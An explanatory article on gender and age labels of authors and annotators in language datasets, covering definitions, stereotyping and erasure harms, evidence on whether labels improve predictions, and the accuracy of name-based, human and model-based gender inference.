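# Labelling people by gender and age in language datasets: stereotyping risks and more inclusive practice

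## What gender and age labels record

Gender and age labels record the gender and age of the person who wrote or spoke each item in a dataset. They are common in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Researchers use them to study how language differs between groups, to train programs that guess who wrote a text, and to check whether a system works equally well for different groups. Most labels are coarse. Gender is usually male or female, and age is a number of years or a band such as "20s".

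Critics object that gender and age labels encourage people to treat an average difference between groups as a fact about each member, and that a short list of categories leaves some people without one that fits. Both objections are hard to judge without knowing what a given label was meant to record, which datasets often leave unspecified. Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, reviewed several well-known studies of gender and language and found that hardly any defined "gender".

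### One row of a dataset

Here is an invented row from a collection of social media posts.

| Text | Author ID | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| my gran is teaching me to knit ♥ exams can wait | 04172 | F | 20s |

The row looks the same whether the F is a self-reported, perceived or inferred label. It is self-reported if the author ticked "female" when opening the account. It is perceived if an annotator, a person who labels data by hand, read the post, looked at the profile photo and decided that the author was a woman. It is inferred if a program worked out the gender from the author's first name.

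Even when we know where the F came from, we may not know what it refers to. It could mean the sex on the author's birth certificate, the author's own sense of being a woman, or only the impression the author makes on strangers. The age label is ambiguous too. "20s" might come from a date of birth or from someone's guess based on the word "exams", and it might describe the author's age when the post was written or when a researcher compiled the data, perhaps years later.

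### Sex, gender and grammar

The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) defines sex as a set of bodily traits: genitalia, gonads, chromosomes, hormones and secondary sex characteristics. Medical staff usually record a baby's sex from the external genitalia alone. An estimated 1.7% of people are intersex, meaning that their traits do not all correspond to a single sex.

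The panel defines gender as combining a person's gender identity (who they are, by their own account), their gender expression (how they signal it through clothes, hair and behaviour) and the expectations that a culture attaches to sex traits. Transgender people have a gender that differs from the sex recorded at their birth, while cisgender people have a gender that matches it. Non-binary people have a gender that is not exclusively man or woman. The panel cautions that some people who fit the definition of transgender do not call themselves that, which matters for anyone counting transgender people.

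Perceived gender is the gender other people take someone to be. They judge it from voice, face and movement, according to research summarised in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026). They also judge it from writing. For *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (2014), Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues built an online game in which players saw 20 to 40 tweets by a Dutch Twitter user and guessed the user's sex and age. One 16-year-old boy wrote things like "lalaloveya" followed by a heart, and 77% of the 181 players who saw his tweets took him for a girl. He talked mostly with female friends and may have picked up their style. Another user, a 40-year-old woman, joked about the fall of the Dutch cabinet, and only 46% of players guessed that she was a woman.

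The researchers call the answer key in that game "biological sex", but annotators had compiled it from tweets, profiles and pages on sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn. So the game compared perceived labels with other perceived labels that were based on more information.

For most people, all these readings of "F" agree, which is probably why so few dataset creators specify which one they mean. For a transgender man, "F" is accurate if the column records sex at birth but wrong if it records gender. The National Academies panel makes the same point about surveys, where transgender and intersex respondents cannot tell how to answer a single question about "sex" or "gender".

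The word that the letter stands for also does little to show whether a column records sex or gender. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) notes that datasets for automatic gender recognition often list "male" and "female", which are terms for sex, as their genders. *GKnow* (2026), a test of what language models have learned about gender, accepts "female", "male", "woman" and "man" because NLP datasets already use both pairs. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, knowingly use "female" and "male" for gender and note that the distinction is itself open to dispute. Others avoid the two words because they suggest sex. Since there is no shared convention, readers need a written definition to know what the column holds.

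Grammatical gender is a separate concept that sorts nouns into classes according to the forms that other words take to agree with them. Italian marks it on nouns, pronouns, articles and adjectives, while English shows gender only in its pronouns, as *ConGA* (2026), a set of annotation guidelines for machine translation, explains. The grammatical gender of the word for a table carries no information about people. Cao and Daumé also distinguish lexical, referential and social gender. Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as with "mother". Referential gender appears when a form such as "she" refers to an actual person. Social gender covers expectations. Many listeners who hear "My cousin is a librarian" picture a woman, though nothing in the sentence requires it. In the invented row, "gran" is lexically feminine, which is a fact about the grandmother. An annotator who puts F because of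 the knitting has relied on social gender.

### Three views of gender

Any gender column reflects some idea of what gender is, whether or not that idea is stated. Larson describes three such ideas and argues that none is right for every purpose.

In the everyday or "folk" view, sex and gender are the same thing, and it is obvious that there are two kinds of people. Larson thinks this view can suit a study of how people's language relates to how they understand their own gender, since many participants will hold it.

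On the performative view, which draws on the philosopher Judith Butler, gender is behaviour that follows social norms and so sustains them. Writing is part of that behaviour. This view suits research on how people use language to resist the everyday view of gender, for instance in transgender communities, or on how people of one gender adopt the habits of another without changing how they identify. A fixed label such as F fits this view poorly, because the same author may write differently to a grandmother and to a football team.

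The psychological approach keeps masculine and feminine as two poles and measures how close each person comes to them. Its best-known instrument, the Bem Sex Role Inventory of 1974, classes self-reliance, independence and athleticism as masculine, and loyalty, sympathy and sensitivity as feminine. Larson's example of a good use is a company that wants to reach independent, athletic customers and looks for those traits instead of gender. Participants must fill in a questionnaire, so the method cannot be used for most text that researchers collect from the web. It also goes out of date. A later analysis, which Larson cites, found that women's masculinity scores on the inventory had climbed steadily over 15 years, presumably because gender roles had changed since the questions were written.

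Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, are much more critical of the everyday view. They call it inaccurate, because intersex, transgender and non-binary people exist, and incompatible with fair language technology, because it is certain to leave some of those people out. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) gives an example from technical work, where some bias tests tie words for body parts to "he" and "she", which implies that nobody with a prostate could be "she".

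Larson and Devinney and colleagues disagree less than it seems. Larson defends studying people who hold the everyday view, whereas Devinney and colleagues object to researchers who build it into their methods. A researcher can study people who hold that view without building it into the method, provided the labels come from the participants. Devinney and colleagues prefer the performative view, but they concede that a large collection of text, taken in aggregate, shows how a society produces its gender categories and does not preserve individual performances.

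### Age in years and age in life

Nguyen and colleagues report that the sociolinguist Penelope Eckert distinguished three senses of age in 1997. Chronological age is the number of years since a person's date of birth. Biological age is physical maturity. Social age depends on life events, and therefore on whether someone is, for example, a pupil, a parent or a retiree. In *Emerging Adulthood in Sociolinguistics*, Bigham (2012) quotes Eckert's description of age as a person's place in the social order at a particular moment.

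One 24-year-old may be sitting exams while another works full-time and raises two children. Their posts will differ in topic and vocabulary, but the label "20s" covers both. The word "exams" in the invented row is evidence of social age, and it fits a 45-year-old on an evening course just as well.

Researchers still mostly use date of birth. Hejná and Jespersen write in *The coming of age* that most experimental studies of language variation and change assume it reflects social and biological age too. This assumption may do little harm for schoolchildren, whose lives follow a common timetable, but it is riskier for adults. Perceived age can also be wrong, and players in the Twitter game often thought older users were younger than they were.

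### Where the labels occur

The oldest use of these labels is author profiling, which means predicting traits such as gender and age from a person's writing. Nguyen and colleagues list datasets of tweets, blogs, YouTube material, social network chats and telephone conversations. Speech corpora, which are collections of recordings for building and testing speech technology, may also record each speaker's gender and age. Biological age probably matters more in speech than in text, since a voice ages with the body.

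Labels may also describe the annotators. If several people judge whether a post is offensive, a researcher may want to know whether their answers vary with their own gender or age. Devinney and colleagues found two papers in which at least one annotator identified as non-binary or "other".

In two newer kinds of data, synthetic personas and some fairness tests, there may be no real person behind the label. Synthetic personas are fictional but realistic people described by a language model, and their gender and age are part of the specification. For the fairness test in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), researchers composed phrases that resembled the writing of primary-school children, asked language models for the gender and age of the imagined writer, and coded the answers as girl, boy or non-binary. There was no real child to check the answers against,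 so the labels record the models' associations.

All of these differ from labels on people whom a text mentions. *ConGA* is about those labels, since a translator needs to know whether "the doctor" in a sentence is a woman. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) complain in *Language (Technology) is Power* that research on bias uses the same word for prejudice expressed in a text and for unfair treatment of its author. In the invented row, the gran is the person mentioned, and the person she is teaching to knit is the writer. The subject here is the writer or speaker. Occasionally the writer is also the person mentioned, as in an autobiography written in the third person.

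### Stereotypes, erasure and other harms

A stereotype is a belief about a group that people apply to its members whether or not it fits them. The players who saw hearts and guessed "girl" applied a stereotype to a boy. Scholars disagree about whether a stereotype has to be negative. Blodgett and colleagues classified papers under stereotyping when they dealt with negative generalisations, whereas Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, include positive and neutral ones. The broader definition is more useful for labelled text, where a typical claim, such as "women use more emoticons", isn't insulting but is still false of many women.

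Corvi and colleagues class "Women are terrible at math" as a stereotype, but not "Sally is terrible at math", since that may simply be true of Sally. FairPrism, a dataset of 5,000 prompts and AI responses with human judgements, classes the second sentence as a stereotype too, but a milder one. If Corvi and colleagues are right, marking one author as F does not stereotype anyone. Stereotyping starts when someone generalises about all the authors marked F and applies the result to another author.

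Essentialism goes further and explains the difference by a fixed nature that the members of a category share. A researcher who counts more hearts in the F rows and concludes that women are affectionate by nature is making this move, because the counts show only a difference in frequency. Devinney and colleagues quote published papers that dismiss the sentence "he gave birth" as meaningless or biologically false, although transgender men do give birth. Labels may encourage this way of thinking. Blodgett and colleagues, drawing on *How stereotypes are shared through language* by Beukeboom and Burgers, argue that group labels can serve as the basis of stereotypes because they mark the boundaries of a category. Their argument concerns the words people use for one another, but it could plausibly be extended to a column in a data file.

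Misgendering means referring to or classifying a person as a gender that is not theirs. A translation program misgenders a woman in the source text when it refers to her as "he". According to *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026), misgendering harms both the person and transgender and non-binary people generally, whom the practice treats as illegitimate.

Erasure is leaving a group out of the data or the categories, so that systems treat it as if it did not exist. A gender column that allows only M and F does this to non-binary writers. Liu and colleagues want anyone who alleges erasure to say who disappears, where, what the material was supposed to reflect, what better alternative was available, and which past wrong the omission continues. They wrote this test for system outputs, but it also applies to the column. The column was supposed to reflect the writers'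 genders, a third value or a free-text box was available, and the omission continues a long refusal to recognise non-binary people. The argument would have to be different for a column that openly records sex at birth.

These are all representational harms, which concern how a system portrays a group or whether it acknowledges the group. Allocational harms concern what members of the group receive, such as jobs or credit. Cao and Daumé describe how a representational harm can lead to an allocational one. A program that extracts work experience from résumés may fail to connect "she" in an old document with "he" in a new one, so a candidate who has transitioned could lose part of their employment record. Of the 146 papers on bias that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it.

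Researchers disagree about how to classify unequal performance, such as when a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with older speakers. Blodgett and colleagues classed it as a representational harm in 2020, while Corvi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues treat it as a separate "quality-of-service" harm. It seems closer to an allocational harm, because the speaker gets a worse service regardless of what anyone thinks of the group.

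Remedies for one harm can cause another. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, studied programs that attach descriptive tags to images. Removing the tags for social groups stops a program from presenting those groups as natural and fixed, but it can also erase them. Katzman and colleagues suggest that the choice should depend on how the program is used. A social media platform might drop certain tags, while the makers of a tool that describes pictures to blind people might judge erasure the worse outcome. Dataset makers face the same choice with a gender or age column, because leaving it out prevents people from being sorted by it but also prevents anyone from finding out that the recogniser fails older women.

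## Deciding whether a dataset needs the labels

The first decision about a gender or age column is whether to include one. Larson offers four guidelines relevant to this decision. They concern gender, but Larson suggests they may suit other social categories, and most of the reasoning also applies to age.

### Larson's guidelines

1. Say what "gender" means in the study. A researcher can quote an existing definition or simply state what the variable measures.
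2. Use gender as a variable only if the research question requires it.
3. Explain how each person or text got its label.
4. Respect the difficulty that some people have in stating their gender. Even adding "other" to "male" and "female" on a form may insult them.

The rule about necessity determines whether the column should exist. Larson expects researchers to keep breaking it out of habit, because gender seems easy to ask about and splitting the results by the answers takes no effort. Larson's remedy for the temptation to think "I wonder if the women responded differently than the men" is not to ask for gender in the first place. There is also a statistical reason for restraint, since anyone who compares enough groups on enough measures will find some differences by chance.

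A reviewer of Larson's paper objected that this rule might discourage people from checking their systems for bias. Larson replied that the rule allows the use of gender for such checks because they require it, but that anyone planning one should follow the other three guidelines from the start.

The ethical grounds come from the Belmont Report of 1979, which guides American research with human participants. Its three principles include respect for persons and beneficence. Respect for persons means letting people make an informed choice about taking part and giving weight to their considered opinions. A researcher who guesses participants' genders disregards the opinion that matters most, which is the participants' own. Beneficence means doing no harm, and getting the most benefit for the least harm. A label that nobody uses has no benefit that could justify even a small risk.

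The third principle, justice, means that one group should not bear the burdens of research while another gets the benefits. Fairspeech, a speech dataset from Meta, may have fallen short of this principle. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset's creators left out non-binary speakers because there were too few recordings of them. Those speakers had apparently recorded their voices and disclosed their gender for a fairness test that could not show anything about non-binary people.

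Larson also counts sound method as an ethical duty. Researchers fail in that duty when they leave a variable undefined or a label unexplained, because nobody can repeat a study without knowing where its labels came from. Larson gives the example of a 2010 study by Rao and colleagues, who looked for Twitter users through sororities, fraternities and "male and female hygiene products", labelled them on that basis, and then tried to predict the labels from tweets. A high score in such a study may only mean that the program has learned the researchers' own ideas about men and women.

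### The argument over collecting the data

The strongest reason to collect the labels is that without them nobody can show that a system fails one group more than another. In *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2022) used a language model to classify customer reviews from five countries as positive, neutral or negative. Its average score was 68.4 out of 100 on women's reviews and 65.7 on men's, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

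Deleting the label column does not close a performance gap between groups. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the general point that removing sensitive attributes is not enough to guarantee fairness. A text or speech system can still do worse on the vocabulary, topics or voices that are more common in one group. Sheppard and colleagues cite a test of speech models on Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection, in which every model did significantly worse for speakers who gave their gender as "other". The test had as few as eight such speakers in some languages, so the result is only a first indication, but it could not have been found without the gender label.

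Against this, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) lists the risks of holding demographic data. Someone may identify individuals from seemingly aggregate results. An organisation may reuse data from a fairness test for another purpose (function creep). Users may stop trusting a company that asks for this data.

The obvious way to reuse the labels in a language dataset is to train a program that detects gender or age. *DADIT* (2024) is a dataset of Italian Twitter users labelled with both. A classifier trained on it, with no German data, was among the best at predicting German users' gender and the best of those tested at predicting their age. Labelling one group can therefore expose others who never consented. Sheppard and colleagues worry about "gaydar" programs, which are meant to detect sexual orientation, and point out that voices are harder to anonymise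 than text.

The case for collecting labels assumes that people will answer and that someone will use the answers to compare groups. Auditors examined a public employment agency's records for *Applied and Filtered* (2026) and found that 24% of entries had no gender recorded. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and work experience, so the auditors could have found a gap in who got shortlisted but not explained it. Labels also can't account for people who are missing from the dataset. If older customers give up on a voice assistant in the first week, a comparison of error rates among the remaining users will miss them.

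The case against collecting labels is weaker when similar data already exist. A German platform that refuses to label its users does little to protect them if a classifier trained on Italians also works on them. The risk that labels will identify the people they describe is harder to dismiss. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) lists the profiles of annotators who rated tweets for intimacy. Only one was a non-binary white college graduate aged 25 to 29, so anyone who knew that this person had taken part could pick out all of their ratings. This risk is greatest for members of small groups, who are often the people a fairness test is meant to help.

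The deciding factors are how many people the labels cover and what others can do with them. A fairness test needs labels only on the test data. Casual Conversations V2, another speech dataset from Meta, has about 5,600 paid speakers who provided their own gender labels, and its licence allows developers to evaluate models on it but not to train them. A licence won't stop someone determined to misuse the data, but labelling a few thousand people who chose to take part creates much less exposure than labelling every user of a platform.

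### Do the labels improve predictions?

Some researchers instead want the labels because they expect a program to interpret a text better if it is given the writer's gender and age, much as a listener takes into account whether a speaker is a teenager or a grandparent.

Hovy (2015), in *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, tested this on Trustpilot reviews in Danish, French, German, and British and American English. Reviewers could state their gender and birth year. Hovy guessed missing genders from first names, so the data mixed self-reported and inferred labels. He trained separate classifiers for men and women, and for people under 35 and over 45, and compared them with classifiers trained on a mixture. Men reviewed computer shops most often, while women reviewed pet shops most often, which could have produced a spurious advantage in identifying topics. Hovy therefore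 kept only the five most frequent topics that both groups had written about, with equal numbers of reviews from each group.

The table gives the average F1 scores across the five countries. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a category's items that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it picks that category.

| Label used | Task | F1 without label | F1 with label |
|---|---|---|---|
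| Gender | Sentiment | 61.92 | 62.16 |
| Gender | Topic | 55.95 | 56.43 |
| Gender | Author's age group | 59.15 | 59.53 |
| Age | Sentiment | 55.89 | 56.44 |
| Age | Topic | 53.22 | 53.26 |
| Age | Author's gender | 57.05 | 57.59 |

No average gain reached 0.6 points. The label helped in 23 of the 30 individual comparisons, but only eight of those improvements were statistically significant, and for German topics the classifier that ignored age was significantly better. A system that uses the label also has to know the gender or age of everyone whose text it processes, a drawback the scores don't measure.

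Hung and colleagues, including Hovy, returned to the same reviews using transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They gave a multilingual model extra training in which it filled in missing words in reviews and predicted the reviewer's gender or age group. The gender training raised the model's sentiment score from 67.0 to 68.6 in the better of two versions. Training on the same extra reviews without the labels raised it to 68.0, so most of the improvement came from the extra reviews. On topics, the model trained without labels scored slightly higher, at 62.2 against 62.1.

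A second confound could explain the apparent benefit. The multilingual model had learned over 100 languages, none very thoroughly, and extra reviews in four of them improved its general command of those languages. When the researchers started from models built for a single language, gender labels added 0.6 points on sentiment over the same training without labels, which was not statistically significant. Age labels made the result worse. In one analysis, the researchers still found a small benefit for sentiment from the gender training, but they judged the overall effect negligible.

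These experiments used models that are now old. More recent work has focused on predicting an annotator's answers, such as whether a comment is toxic, from traits like gender and age.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing annotators' demographic groups helps a model predict their ratings, using 5,002 annotators and 22,360 comments. Their basic model learned each annotator's rating habits. They then added a component for each gender, age, education or sexual orientation group and, as a control, did the same with annotators shuffled into random groups. For women, the F1 score was 62.23 with no groups, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with the random ones. No difference for any group was significant. The ecological fallacy is assuming that a pattern in a group holds for each member. Women may find a type of comment more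 toxic on average, but that average does little to predict how a particular woman will rate it, especially if the model has already been trained on her other ratings.

The 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues covered five tasks and 2,614 annotators, and used a much larger model, Llama 3 8B. Giving the model each annotator's gender, age, race and education improved its predictions for people it had seen in training, but an arbitrary ID number improved them far more. For new annotators, the profile made almost no difference. To find out why, the researchers compared annotators who had a unique combination of traits with those who had a common one. Nearly all the improvement was for annotators with unique profiles, because the model was using those profiles as ID numbers. Developers who want to model disagreement should therefore keep a pseudonymous annotator ID before they consider a gender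 column.

Some results are more favourable. In *Gen-Z* (2023), an annotator's age helped to predict how polite that person would find a text. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) split a hate speech dataset into training and test data in 1,400 random ways to find out when annotators' profiles help. The profiles helped most when people had largely agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. The model can learn clear patterns from comments people agree on, and the profiles can then help explain why they disagree about others. In one favourable case, real profiles raised the model's score from 64.7 to 66.0 on a scale where guessing gives 50, while shuffled profiles lowered it slightly. In an unfavourable case, the profiles changed nothing. The method also mattered. Simply adding the profile to a language model's prompt lowered the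 score in five of six trials.

Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group can also introduce a stereotype. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) asked 23 models to rate texts, first with no profile and then from the viewpoint of a particular group. On a scale from 0 to 1, women rated comments only 0.003 more offensive than annotators did overall. Telling instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039, thirteen times the real difference, and moved them further from women's actual answers. Age made no measurable difference to these models' ratings. Models without instruction tuning did move closer to the groups named in their prompts, so the stereotyping probably comes from instruction tuning.

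Prediction is therefore a poor reason to label authors. The early gains were tiny and mostly had other explanations. Labelling annotators is easier to justify when the task is contested, but a developer should first show that the real labels improve prediction more than shuffled ones do.

### Three decisions

An online shop that wants a sentiment classifier to sort its product reviews, for example, should leave gender and age labels out of its dataset. More reviews would help at least as much as the labels, and to get the labels the shop would have to ask every customer for their gender and age. The gap between men's and women's reviews is a reason to test the classifier, but the shop can do that on an existing labelled collection. If the classifier's scores start to affect customers, for instance by deciding whose complaints staff read first, the shop should ask a sample of volunteers for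 their gender and age and use the answers only for testing.

An audit of a speech recogniser does need the labels, because it tests whether the system makes more mistakes with some groups of speakers. The auditors need the word error rate (word errors in a transcript divided by words spoken) for each gender and age group. They should collect self-reported labels and use them only for testing. They should tell speakers the purpose before recording, and decide in advance who may see the labels and when to delete them. They should also recruit enough people from each group they intend to report on, or they will repeat what happened with Fairspeech. The sample should include former users, since some may have left because the recogniser didn't understand them.

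A marketing profiler guesses what customers are like to choose advertisements for them. Gender and age labels should stay out of both its training data and the customer profiles. A company that sells running shoes can find runners better by asking people whether they run, or by looking at what they have bought, than by using their gender. But a profiler without a gender column can still treat women and men differently, for example by showing job advertisements mainly to people who read about cars. If the advertisements are for jobs, housing or credit, the company should check who sees them, using volunteers who state their gender and age, and keep those answers out of the profiler.

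## Obtaining labels: self-report, names, human guesses and software

The quickest way to get gender labels is to look for people where their gender seems obvious. In 2010, Rao and colleagues found about 500 Twitter users of each gender through sororities, fraternities and hygiene products.

Predicting gender from such data is circular. Suppose a student follows her sorority's account and fills her tweets with hearts. The researchers label her F because she follows the sorority, and their program learns from her and her friends to associate hearts with F. The users in the test data also came from sororities and fraternities, so the program does well, although nobody has asked any user their gender. A woman who follows no such account and tweets mostly about chess is in neither the training nor the test data, so misclassifying her can't lower the score.

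Rao and colleagues reported that women used more emoticons, ellipses and stretched spellings such as "nooo waaay". This may well be true of sorority members, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that results from people who display their gender strongly may not hold for a more random sample. Other researchers met this problem when they tried to classify Twitter users' politics. Larson sees a related weakness in a 2006 blog study by Herring and Paolillo, who decided bloggers' genders partly from language they thought indicated gender.

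Labels taken from the text are easier to defend if they describe only what the text shows. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset, labels a sentence for gender only if it contains a specific cue to the speaker's gender, and most sentences have no label. It states that the labels describe evidence in the text, not anyone's identity, and warns against using models trained on the data to judge real people without further testing and human review. By that standard, Rao and colleagues' column would have been sound if its values had been "found through a sorority" and "found through a fraternity".

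### Names

A tool that guesses gender from names starts with a list of people whose sex or gender is on record, such as the baby names held by the US Social Security Administration. For each name, the tool calculates the share of women. If 77% of the Leslies on the list are women, any new Leslie has a 77% chance of being a woman. Many researchers convert that probability into a single label, so every Leslie becomes F and the label is wrong for 23% of them. In 2014, Bamman and colleagues used census data on first names to label Twitter users by gender.

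Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) point out in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* that a list of names and genders almost never covers the people a researcher wants to label. Andrea is usually a woman in the United States and a man in Italy. They also give the example of Leslie, who is much more likely to be a woman in the American Sociological Association's section on sex and gender, where women make up 83% of members, than in its section on mathematical sociology, where they make up 33%. American birth statistics also record no babies as non-binary.

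To measure the errors, Lockhart and colleagues emailed 139,882 people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication journals and asked about their gender, ethnicity and other traits; 19,924 took part. The researchers then ran the participants' published names through four tools. The table gives some results for genderize.io, the most popular tool.

| Group | Share whose gender the tool got wrong |
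|---|---|
| All respondents | 4.6% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
| Non-binary people | 100% |

The tool was wrong about women 3.5 times as often as about men. Even among cisgender people, it was wrong more often about those who were disabled. The error rate for transgender people is so high mainly because many of them are also non-binary. Non-binary people made up 92% of the transgender people whom the tool misgendered. The error rate for transgender men was 8%. The comparison included only 97 transgender people, so the figures for them are rough.

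Writing Chinese names in the Latin alphabet, as English-language databases do, removes information about gender. 张伟 is a masculine name and 张薇 a feminine one, but both become "Zhang, Wei", and no amount of extra data will let a tool tell them apart. A researcher who used a tool's gender labels to compare how journals treat Chinese women and men would put nearly half of the women in the men's group.

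A tool's failure on non-binary people barely affects its overall accuracy, because they are a small share of most samples. Suppose 100 of 10,000 authors are non-binary, and a tool that can answer only "male" or "female" is right about 98% of the other 9,900. It labels 9,702 authors correctly, so its overall accuracy is 97%, but it is wrong about all 100 non-binary authors, who account for a third of its 298 errors. Even with name data good enough to label every man and woman correctly, the tool would be 99% accurate overall and would still misgender all 100 non-binary authors.

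Now suppose the answer key is also binary. Whoever compiled it either left out the non-binary authors or labelled them male or female. If the key leaves them out, the tool scores 98%. If it labels them male or female, the tool's label counts as correct whenever it matches the key's wrong one, and the score could again be about 98%. Either way, nobody counts the 100 errors, and the tool looks slightly better than it would with an accurate key.

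Lockhart and colleagues could count these errors because their survey let people answer "non-binary" or describe themselves. In *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a careful recent test, Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026) used marathon results because runners state their own gender. They object that most earlier tests took people's gender from web searches, photographs or even names, so the reference labels could share the tools' biases. But they sampled only women and men, in equal numbers, so they could not count errors for non-binary runners.

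Accuracy in their test depended heavily on where people came from. Across 11,999 runners from 137 countries, the best tool, NamSor, had an error rate of 4.8%, compared with 8.0% for genderize.io and 8.7% for Gender API. Names that a tool couldn't classify counted as errors. NamSor's error rate was 0.4% for Europeans and 12.8% for Asians, and genderize.io failed on half of the runners from Singapore. A tool that does well on a mostly European list may therefore do badly on an international one.

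Researchers often deal with doubtful names by keeping only the guesses that the tool rates as likely to be right. When Sebo and colleagues kept only NamSor's guesses with at least 90% confidence, the share of wrong labels among them fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but the overall failure rate rose to 21.7% because so many runners had no label. This filtering reduces misgendering but leaves people out, and they are likely to be those whose names are hard for the tool to classify, such as people with romanised Chinese names.

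A language model can also guess gender from names, without a separate list. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to estimate the share of men and women among the authors in a Japanese library collection. Most of the authors were too obscure for the researchers to check its guesses directly, so they tested it on existing lists of names, where its average accuracy was 94%. This figure applies to typical male and female names and doesn't measure how often the model was wrong about the authors in the collection. The lists also had equal numbers of male and female names and no third category.

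This case is also the best argument for guessing gender from names, because nobody can survey authors who died decades ago. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (2018) argues more generally that asking people is more accurate and more respectful, but that large historical studies can't do it, so automated guessing is unavoidable. Lockhart and colleagues disagree that guessing is unavoidable, arguing that researchers seldom guess people's sexuality or disability from their names, however useful the information would be, and that a study can do without gender too.

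Name-based labels are the right ones for studying whether reviewers treat a paper differently when its author has a feminine name, because the reviewers are reacting to the name. Estimates for a whole group are also safer than labels for individuals. A researcher can estimate that 100 people named Leslie include 77 women and 23 men without labelling any of them, and then survey part of the group to find out how far off the estimate is. This approach would suit the Japanese library study, but it would not justify putting an M or F beside each author in a published dataset, especially if the authors are alive and can be asked by email.

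### Human guesses

Annotators can consider everything a person writes, and Nguyen and colleagues used a Twitter game to test how much this helps. They drew 200 Dutch users at random from the test portion of a larger collection. Their annotators had marked 102 of these users as female and 98 as male, and most of the users were under 20. The researchers replaced names in the tweets with similar ones and removed links and usernames, so players could judge only by the writing.

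Between May and August 2013, players made 46,903 guesses. The researchers excluded repeat sessions by the same player and sessions in which someone had entered an age of 8 or below, or 80 or above. This left 41,989 guesses, about 210 for each user. The table compares the majority guess for each user with the answer key.

| Majority guess | Male in the answer key | Female in the answer key |
|---|---|---|
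| Male | 82 | 16 |
| Female | 16 | 86 |

The crowd was right about 168 of the 200 users, or 84%. Individual players who made at least seven guesses were right only 71% of the time on average, which matters because few projects can collect 210 opinions on each author. A simple classifier trained on the words in other users' tweets was right 69% of the time. It misjudged 21 of the 32 users whom the crowd misjudged, so both were wrong about 10.5% of the whole sample.

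Nguyen and colleagues conclude that between 10.5% and 16% of the users do not write in the way the crowd associates with their sex. Some of these users may write more conventionally elsewhere. Every player saw the same tweets by a given person, so an untypical selection would have misled them all. The reference labels could also be wrong for some users, because they too came from annotators. More players would not have solved either problem.

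The researchers also placed each user on a scale according to the share of players who guessed "male". The men and women overlapped considerably, whereas they would have formed two separate groups, one near each end, if men and women wrote in two distinct ways. Some users were near the ends, such as a 15-year-old girl who wrote about her friends, stretched her words and used hearts, and whom 96% of 220 players recognised as female. Others were in the middle, or on the side where most players guessed the wrong sex. Players also tended to disagree more about older women than about younger ones. Anyone who publishes perceived labels could preserve this information by recording the share of votes instead of only the winning answer.

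In *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016) examined what misleads people. They paid American annotators to judge 2,607 English-language Twitter users, with nine people reading 20 tweets by each user, and checked the guesses against the gender that the users had given on other websites. Individual guesses were right 75.7% of the time and majority guesses 85.8% of the time, much as in the Dutch game. Nine guesses were hardly more accurate than five. Adding annotators cancels out individual errors but can't correct a belief that most of them share.

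The Dutch crowd had made equal numbers of mistakes in each direction, but these annotators mistook men for women more often than women for men. They relied too much on topic, treating sport, politics, business and technology as stronger signs of a man than they were, and feelings, shopping, housework and beauty as stronger signs of a woman. They also overestimated how much more joy women express than men, and how much more anger and fear men express than women.

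These stereotypes had some basis in fact, because women in the sample did use words such as "pretty" and "gorgeous" more than men. Using these words had a correlation of 0.35 with being a woman, but 0.42 with being guessed to be a woman. The annotators applied a real average difference too confidently to individuals, including men who used those words.

A second experiment, with 826 users who had given their year of birth in a survey, found the same pattern with age. The average of nine guesses was about six years off, and annotators usually underestimated the ages of older people. They took golf as a sign of age and anger as a sign of youth, although neither was significantly linked to age in the data.

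A program trained on perceived labels learns these mistakes too. Flekova and colleagues trained one classifier on the annotators' majority guesses and another on the self-reported genders of the same 2,607 people, then tested both on over 11,000 others. The classifier trained on self-reports was right 85.3% of the time and recognised 86% of the men. The one trained on guesses was right 83.4% of the time and recognised only 79% of the men, because it had learned the annotators' tendency to take men for women. Nearly all of the overall loss of two points fell on men who did not write as the annotators expected.

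### Language models

Language models can label people much faster than human annotators, but recent tests give little reason to trust their answers about individuals. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) tested how well five models could guess whether a speaker in the European Parliament was male or female from the text of a speech. Their accuracy ranged from 60% to 65%. Men gave 59% of the speeches in the test, so always answering "male" would have been about as accurate as the weakest model.

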